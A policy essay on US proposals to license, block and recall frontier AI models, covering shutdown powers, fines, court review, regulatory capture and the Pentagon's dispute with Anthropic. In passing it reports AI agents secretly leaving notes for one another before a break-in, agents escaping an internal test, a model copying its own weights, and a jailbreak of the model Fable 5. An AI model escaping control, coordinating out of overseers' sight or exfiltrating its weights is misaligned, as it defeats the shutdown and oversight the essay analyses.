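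A developer could have asked for a second review or appealed to the Secretary of Commerce, and each could have taken another 90 days. A developer that lost its first review and tried both in turn might have waited 270 days, long enough for its model to become outdated. The bill also did not address the risk that developers might lose control of a model. It lapsed two weeks after its introduction, when that Congress ended.

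OpenAI's proposal would give the government much less power. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines the blueprint the company published on June 2, 2026. CAISI would have to evaluate frontier models before release, but it could not block one, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan points out that the requirement would therefore be effective only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to evaluate every release on time. An unfavorable evaluation could still help people sue the developer later, because the blueprint would keep companies liable for severe harms. But the blueprint includes this liability only as a general principle and leaves the details to Congress.

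Senate majority leader John Thune and senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would go further. They discussed letting the government block the release of unsafe models, a decision developers could then challenge in federal court, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Under Anthropic's draft, the government has to win in court before it can act. The negotiators had not agreed on how much power the government should hold or who should run the safety tests.

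In September Semafor called the Senate proposal the only viable bill before 2027, but the senators had not published the text by mid-month. Newsquawk relayed a Punchbowl report that disagreements with Anthropic had put the agreement on hold.

Two other proposals concern access to models. In September, opponents blocked a bill that would have given the government 45 days of access. The SAFE AI Act, which proposes government evaluators, was still an outline in early December.

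### The June order under each standard

The table compares the four proposals whose texts are public and would let the government stop a model.

| Proposal | Who decides | What the government must show | Time limits and appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | One of four kinds of incident has occurred | No time limit; reconsideration by the department and review by an appeals court |
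| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Secretary of Commerce | An imminent catastrophic risk | 45 days, then renewable 90-day orders; a hearing on request, but little court review in the first 45 days |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge | A foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The government must win in court first |
| 2024 Senate bill | An under secretary of commerce | A review before release found that the developer had not reduced weapons or cyber risks enough | No time limit; a second review or an appeal to the Secretary |

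Only the FRONTIER Act would plausibly have let the government stop Fable 5 on June 12, and only provisionally. Officials had Amazon's report of a jailbreak and a general fear of what foreign users might do with the model. There is no public evidence that anyone had used the jailbreak in an attack.

The Secretary of Commerce could have issued a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act after making a preliminary judgment that a catastrophe was imminent. An official who believed the jailbreak had produced a working cyber weapon might have made that judgment. At the hearing, however, Anthropic could have presented its finding that eight other models reproduced the same exploit, which would have made a final order hard to justify.

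Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the department would have needed an incident to act. It could have argued that a jailbroken model acts against its developer's instructions in a high-stakes setting, which is one of the bill's examples of losing control. But Amazon's researchers were testing the model, and a model that does what its user asks is not obviously pursuing a goal of its own. The sponsors promised in their announcement to deal with models that have "insufficient guardrails," but the bill covers weak safeguards only if they lead to an incident.

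A judge applying Anthropic's draft would probably have refused the order too, unless the government had much stronger classified evidence. The 2024 bill might have stopped Fable 5 before its release. Britain's AI Security Institute jailbroke the model within hours, so American reviewers could well have found its safeguards inadequate. But the bill had no clear procedure for withdrawing a model after release, which is what the government wanted to do on June 12.

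These standards would not prevent another order like the one in June if the government could still use export law. Cimino said that Anthropic's draft "doesn't replace" export controls. The draft's ban on suspensions by other agencies might not help, because the bureau that enforces those controls is part of the Commerce Department. The AI Kill Switch Act also leaves export law alone. Any law meant to replace improvised orders with a fair procedure should explicitly bar officials from using export licenses to avoid that procedure.

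### What defiance would cost

The AI Kill Switch Act would allow fines of up to $20 million a day for ignoring an order and up to $2 million a day for other violations, such as not having a working off switch. Over 18 days, as long as the controls on Fable 5 lasted (June 12 to June 30), those maximums would come to $360 million and $36 million. The department would have to give notice and offer a hearing before it imposed either fine.

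A company that ignored an order for 18 days could be fined $180 million under the FRONTIER Act and $18 million under the 2024 Senate bill. Both bills also allow prison sentences of up to 10 years, which executives would probably fear more than a fine on their company.

A fine of $20 million a day would be ruinous for a developer that earned $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day. But a developer that earned more than $7.3 billion a year from a model could pay the fine out of that revenue and have some left over. The AI Kill Switch Act also lets the attorney general seek a court order, which would be much riskier to defy. In June Anthropic proposed fines tied to a company's global revenue that would rise with repeated violations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Such fines would deter large and small developers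 more evenly.

### Whether a shutdown would work

A company that controls its own servers can stop a model quickly if it has prepared. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI stated that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

Thirty-five seconds is fast by human standards, but 700 agents each taking one action every five seconds would take 4,900 actions before they stopped. Noticing that something is wrong may take much longer than stopping the agents. The agents in the Hugging Face episode began leaving notes for one another in early May, more than two months before the break-in became public.

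Stopping a model doesn't undo what it has already done. An agent that has broken into another company's network may have left programs there that keep running. If a model has copied its weights to someone else's computer, the developer's off switch won't affect the copy. The AI Kill Switch Act sensibly treats unauthorized access to a model's own weights as a loss of control, because that may be the last moment a shutdown would work.

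Partners may also run a model on their own servers. The AI Kill Switch Act partly deals with this by covering companies that operate a large model as well as those that developed it. A cloud company that earned enough from someone else's model would need its own off switch.

A sudden shutdown could be dangerous if a hospital or power company relied on the model. CISA would have to consider this risk when writing its rules. Moving customers to an earlier version would often help, as it did in June. But if every recent version had the same fault, customers would need a different company's model or a way to work without one.

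The department could audit a company after ordering a shutdown, but the bill doesn't require drills beforehand. CISA should require a drill at least once a year, because nobody can be sure a shutdown will work if the company has never practiced one.

### Open weights

A developer that only published its weights would probably fall outside the AI Kill Switch Act, which covers models offered through online services or similar means. The bill is harder to apply to a developer that publishes a model's weights and also earns enough from a hosted version to be covered. That developer would have to be able to shut the model down, but it couldn't shut down copies on other people's computers. Under a strict reading of the bill, it couldn't publish the weights of its largest models, while under a loose reading it would only have to control its own servers. CISA would have to consider how developers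 make weights available when it updated the definitions, so Congress would in effect be leaving a major policy decision to the agency.

The 2024 Senate bill was clearer. It counted publishing a model's weights as deployment, so the review office could have prohibited publication in advance.

The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders and Anthropic's draft both require an imminent risk, which works poorly for open weights. Suppose terrorists would need a year to turn an open model into a biological weapon. The danger might not be imminent on the day of publication, but by the time it was, thousands of people could have copies. To stop a developer from publishing weights, officials should have to show only that the danger is serious and that nobody could reverse the release. After publication, they could still order cloud companies to stop running the model for customers, which would make misuse harder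 for people without powerful computers of their own.

### An agency's order or a judge's

The strongest argument for letting an agency act alone is that some disasters are permanent. Mowshowitz argues that the government must be able to take a model down first and argue about it later. He says the government already did this to Fable 5 "in a terrible ad hoc fashion," and that a formal procedure with a quick court challenge would be much better. The argument for going to a judge first is that officials can be wrong or vindictive, and a mistaken order can do a lot of damage before anyone corrects it.

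Going to court might have added little delay in June, when about a day passed between Amazon's warning and the Commerce Department's letter. Federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, sometimes without hearing from the other side. Mowshowitz points out that the workplace safety law Cimino cited already allows such orders. If Anthropic's draft clearly allowed them too, with a lower burden of proof for the first few days, that would address much of the criticism.

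A few hours could still be too long in some emergencies. Suppose hundreds of agents are attacking a power grid, with a 1% chance each hour of causing $100 billion in damage. Every hour of delay has an expected cost of $1 billion. Mistakenly shutting down a model that earns $20 million a day costs its developer about $20 million in revenue for a one-day shutdown, plus whatever its customers lose, so acting immediately is clearly better. But urgency can't justify keeping the model offline for weeks without a judge's approval, because by then the government has had time to present its evidence.

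Congress could therefore let an agency stop a model for 72 hours and require a judge's approval for anything longer. The judge would consider the harm from both stopping the model and leaving it running. If this rule had applied in June, Fable 5 would have returned on June 15 unless the government had persuaded a judge that evening to keep it offline. Three days is not long to build a technical case, so the government would need people who already knew the model, such as the evaluators the SAFE AI Act would put inside companies. The law would also have to prevent officials from repeatedly renewing the 72-hour order on the same evidence.

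## The risks of concentrating the power to license and recall

A law that lets officials stop a dangerous AI model also lets them stop one by mistake, to punish a critic, or to protect the companies they know best. A government that approves models may also start to decide what those models can say and who can use them. The United States has too little experience with licensing AI to show how often any of this would happen, so most of the evidence comes from how similar powers have been used.

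### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause in its AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated.

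On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), he would designate the company a "supply chain risk," a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without restrictions. He was threatening to treat Anthropic both as a danger to national security and as an essential supplier.

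Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to the military. He then designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts, which reached opposite results. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism. She also found that the government had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand.

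The government gave its reasons in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had been negotiating with Anthropic. Michael warned that the company might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But the evidence showed that Anthropic could not access a model once it was on military systems, and the government eventually argued instead that it couldn't trust the company. Michael had written that the risk grew when Anthropic began "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press." Yet the day after the formal designation, he told Amodei that they were "very close" on a contract.

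On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law in this case, passed in 2018, covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product to deny its function, while the law that Lin applied concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a system. The majority held that the 2018 law doesn't require a bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). It also held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on regulation.

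The government argued that Anthropic's restrictions could endanger military operations. The majority agreed that it was "deeply sobering" to imagine a model shutting down unexpectedly and causing an operation to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Thayer's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) similarly argued that Lin's decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from another company, which Lin agreed it was free to do, but they don't justify ordering contractors to drop Anthropic for unrelated work.

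Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" should be read like the words around it in the law, to mean deliberate subversion. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label. Frazier (2026) adds in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that Congress's debates point to a narrower meaning than the majority's. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may now be more careful about publicizing disputes with the Pentagon.

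In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

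Both cases concern what the government and its contractors buy. A licensing authority would have more power over a developer because it could block sales to all customers. An official willing to call a company a security threat over a contract term might also delay its next model for the same reason. Officials denied that the June order against Claude Fable 5 was retaliation, and nobody has proved that it was.

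### Favored companies and parties

An official could also use a license to help friends. The Center for American Progress describes a president who blocks one company's model while approving a competitor's, perhaps one his family has invested in. Londoño expects a licensing agency to punish politically disfavored companies and claims that the FDA has sometimes imposed extra reviews on drugs for political reasons. The Center and Londoño's organization disagree about most economic policy but describe nearly the same danger.

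However, a president can already do much of this without a licensing law, as the use of export and procurement powers in 2026 showed. Londoño points out that even a flawed licensing law would normally require officials to give public reasons and let companies appeal. The Center for American Progress accepts that the government may need to restrict a model temporarily and says another administration might have acted against Mythos too. Refusing to pass a licensing law therefore doesn't prevent political misuse, and a new law could reduce the danger if it also limited the existing powers.

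### Capture by large developers

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation for themselves and shape it for their own benefit. A rule can bring large gains to a few companies while costing everyone else a little. Suppose a licensing rule keeps out competitors, which earns three AI companies an extra $100 million each and costs 100 million customers $5 each. The customers lose $500 million altogether, but few of them would write to Congress over $5, while each company could afford a team of lobbyists.

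One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new airline onto the main American routes since Congress created the board in 1938. He also found that states tended to set lower weight limits for trucks where trucks competed more directly with railroads.

AI developers may be able to capture their regulators more easily than companies in most industries can. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that regulatory capture is more likely when a technology changes fast, companies know much more than their regulators, and a few firms have most of the resources. Officials who don't understand a technology have to ask people who do, and the best-informed people often work for the companies under review.

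Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen described companies influencing which problems policymakers discuss, 13 mentioned lobbying and other advocacy, and 10 mentioned influence over academic research. The experts worried mostly that capture would lead to weak rules, no rules, or rules that favored some goals too heavily over others. The interviews record expert opinion and don't measure how often companies succeed, but they suggest that Stigler's barriers to new competitors are only part of the problem, since a captured authority might also approve a leading developer's dangerous model.

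Other industries could capture an AI regulator too. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the income of groups such as lawyers, media companies and health care businesses. These groups would have good reasons to ask for strict rules, and a regulator might struggle to distinguish their safety concerns from their commercial ones.

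Capture can also be reversed, though airline passengers waited 40 years for it. In the late 1970s, the Civil Aeronautics Board began opening routes to competition, and in 1978 Congress voted to end most of the board's control over fares and routes, over the opposition of most large airlines. Stigler's theory doesn't easily explain why an industry would lose a regulator that was so useful to it. Leaving AI unregulated would not prevent capture, because the largest developers would then write their own rules.

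### One mistake that binds everyone

A single authority can do great damage through an honest mistake. In February 2020 the FDA authorized a Covid test from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but many public laboratories couldn't get it to work. Other laboratories had developed their own tests but needed the FDA's permission to use them on patients. The agency didn't relax this requirement until February 29, so for about three weeks the United States could find very few cases. The requirement was sensible in normal times because it kept out bad tests, but it left the country with almost no alternative when the official test failed.

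More reviewers can reduce this risk, depending on how they reach a decision. The table assumes three reviewers who each misjudge 10% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, independently of one another.

| Rule for approving a model | Dangerous models approved | Safe models refused |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 10% | 10% |
| Two of three must approve | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three must approve | 0.1% | 27.1% |
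| Any one can approve | 27.1% | 0.1% |

A majority vote among regulators reduces both the chance of approving a dangerous model and the chance of blocking a safe one. If any single regulator can block a release, adding regulators catches almost every dangerous model but also stops many safe ones, which is a reasonable objection to giving several agencies a veto.

Having several reviewers helps less if they share blind spots, for example because they all use one hacking benchmark. They would help more if they designed their own tests, or if they had less reason to defend an earlier approval. Foreign regulators had less reason than the FAA to defend its approval of the Boeing 737 MAX, and they grounded the plane first.

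One authority does have an advantage after a mistake, because it can correct the error for everyone at once.

### Registration and censorship in China

China shows how a government can combine safety checks with political control. Since August 2023, companies offering the public generative AI services that can influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which also oversees internet censorship. Each company submits the results of its own assessment, a list of blocked keywords and its test questions. A provincial office examines the application first, then the national office.

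A technical standard published in 2024 lists 31 risks that companies should test for. Many of them, such as discrimination, privacy violations and stolen trade secrets, would concern any regulator. But the first group covers violations of "core socialist values," which include inciting people to overthrow the government and harming the country's image.

The standard sets three main tests of a model's answers:

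- On a sample of at least 1,000 questions covering all 31 risks, at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable.
- It must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should not answer.
- It must refuse no more than 5% of a sample of questions that it should answer, including some about China's political system and history.

Because of the third test, a company can't pass by making its model refuse all political questions. The model has to answer some of them in a way the government considers acceptable. An otherwise safe model that spoke freely about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square would probably not be approved.

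Chinese companies had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, so the system clearly hasn't stopped them from releasing products. However, it exempts models that a company doesn't offer to the public, which is a large gap. The rules are strict about what a chatbot tells its users but would not cover an incident like the one in which OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test.

China censored the internet long before it had chatbots, so its system doesn't prove that licensing leads to censorship. In the United States, the First Amendment would make it very hard for the government to defend an open demand that models give particular political answers. A law could also limit testing to a few catastrophic dangers, as Amodei has proposed, so that officials would have no legal reason to examine a model's politics.

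Private pressure would be harder to prevent. The Center for American Progress notes that Trump has issued an order against "woke AI," and finds it easy to imagine the administration secretly making political content a condition of releasing a model. There is no evidence that it has done so. But under an unpublished framework, a developer might accept such a demand without the public knowing, rather than lose months of sales.

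Officials could also abuse the power to decide who gets access to a model. Suppose they must approve each organization that wants early access to a new cybersecurity model. They could reject a newspaper that had criticized them, and the newspaper would have to wait longer to find the flaws in its own systems. Officials could say that the newspaper didn't meet their security requirements, and the newspaper would have no way to check.

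### The case for one strong authority

Some secrets are safer when fewer people know them. For example, a good test of whether a model helps someone make a pathogen may contain information that a terrorist would want, and each agency that holds a copy is another place it could be stolen from.

A single authority can usually act faster too. If five agencies must all finish a review within 30 days, and each independently has a 90% chance of doing so, the chance that all five finish on time is about 59%. The agencies would also compete for the same few experts, as 27 national regulators would in the EU.

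Another advantage is that courts and voters know whom to hold responsible if one named official has to sign each order. The Treasury, the Commerce Department, the NSA and the White House all took part in the events of June 2026, and it is still hard to tell who made some of the decisions.

Dividing authority among several regulators can also leave gaps or let companies choose the most lenient one. In 2007 Countrywide, a large American mortgage lender, moved under the supervision of the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency. The office depended on fees from the institutions it supervised, so it had reason to attract more. Two other lenders it supervised, IndyMac and Washington Mutual, failed in 2008, and Congress later abolished the office. AI developers could similarly move training or internal testing to a state or country with weak rules.

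These are good arguments for putting one authority in charge of urgent decisions, but much weaker arguments for letting it review its own work, because a review can happen later and involve outsiders.

### Can an agency still be independent of the president?

Congress used to protect some agencies from political pressure by letting the president fire their leaders only for specific reasons, such as neglect of duty. On June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that this restriction was unconstitutional for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the FTC "unquestionably exercises executive power" and that the president must therefore control it, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026).

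The president can now fire the heads of most independent agencies at will, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026). The Supreme Court had already let Trump dismiss members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). That commission handles recalls of household products and is one of the closest existing equivalents to an AI recall agency.

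A federal agency that licensed or recalled AI models would almost certainly exercise executive power too, so Congress could no longer protect its leaders in this way. The Court treated the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, differently in a second case that day. But in a 2025 order it had called the Fed a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity" and linked it to the country's first national banks, a history that a new AI agency would not share.

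Even before the ruling, formal independence didn't always keep agencies from following the president. The day after Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which was officially independent, denied a request to use Claude and called its use "strictly prohibited." The Securities and Exchange Commission, also officially independent, told staff to remove Claude.

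Congress could still have its own auditor, the Government Accountability Office, retest models and publish its findings. The office couldn't order a recall, because the Supreme Court held in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the law. The *Slaughter* ruling doesn't apply to state agencies, so California could create an independent AI regulator if the state constitution allowed it.

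### Separating the tester, the decision-maker and the reviewer

In the Pentagon case, the same few people negotiated with Anthropic, judged the risk and heard its objections. Michael argued with the company over the contract and then wrote the memo that called it a threat. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the recommendation to Hegseth relied on one from the department's chief information officer. Hegseth announced online that his decision was "final" before Anthropic asked him to reconsider, and he refused the request in June.

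Separate offices within one department would provide limited protection because their heads would all answer to the same secretary. It would be better for evaluators outside that chain of command to test the model and for a named official to decide what to do. Someone that official can't fire should then review the decision.

The National Transportation Safety Board is a partial precedent from aviation. It investigates crashes but doesn't certify aircraft, so it has no approvals of its own to defend. Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in 1975, partly so that it could criticize agencies like the FAA more freely. After *Slaughter*, the president can probably fire the board's members, but firing them during an investigation would at least attract attention.

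### Published thresholds and orders that expire

An official who has to name the test a model failed can't easily hide a political motive. "We don't trust this company" is almost impossible to disprove, but a developer can challenge a claim that its model completed 12 of 20 network attacks when the limit was two. The government could publish that limit and keep the 20 tasks secret.

Any fixed threshold will miss some dangers, because officials can't predict everything a new model might do. A law could let them act on an unlisted danger for a short time if they explained it in writing. The wording of such an exception matters a great deal. The September ruling, for example, depended largely on the word "manipulate." CCIA, a technology trade group, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling broadened what counts as a supply chain risk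 and left contractors uncertain.

Orders should also expire. The supply chain designation took effect immediately and had no end date, so Anthropic has had to work to get it removed. Under time limits like those in the FRONTIER Act, the government would have to act to keep an order in force.

Expiry does little if renewal is automatic. Presidents have to renew national emergencies every year, but they were still renewing the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 more than 45 years later. A renewal should therefore require new evidence, such as a test of the model after the developer's latest fix.

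### Courts, Congress and the states

Judges are the only federal officials in these disputes whom the president can't fire, and Lin's ruling shows how useful that independence can be. She could see the government's internal records and compare its stated reasons with its conduct. In a dispute over an AI model, a judge could also examine classified evidence in private.

But court cases take time, and judges often defer to the government on national security. In April the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with the military during an active conflict. The court issued its final ruling 200 days after Anthropic sued.

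If an agency's order lapsed after 72 hours without a judge's approval, the first court decision would come much sooner. A law on AI recalls should also define the danger narrowly, because the two courts reached different results partly by applying different definitions. Even a fast, independent judge can do little if Congress has given officials almost unlimited discretion.

The Center for American Progress also suggests letting Congress override an order. This would be difficult if the president supported the order. Since a 1983 Supreme Court decision, Congress has generally needed to pass a law to cancel an executive action, and the president can veto that law. In 2019, for example, Congress voted to end the national emergency Trump had declared at the Mexican border. He vetoed the measure, and the House's 248–181 vote to override him fell short of the two-thirds it needed.

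It would be more effective for orders to expire by default, for instance after six months unless Congress passed a law to extend them. Members of Congress are poorly placed to judge a technical dispute about a jailbreak, but they could reasonably decide whether the government should keep a major product off the market for that long. But a divided Congress might let a justified order lapse. Courts should probably handle the early extensions, and Congress only very long ones.

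If a federal agency ignored violations by a company friendly to the president, a state attorney general could still sue that company under state law, or under a federal law that allowed state suits. A state could do much less for a company that the president wanted to punish, because it can't cancel a federal order. State officials have political interests too, and an ambitious attorney general might sue a developer mainly for publicity. Congress could limit this risk by letting states enforce published federal requirements and collect fines, while leaving nationwide shutdowns to the federal government and the courts.
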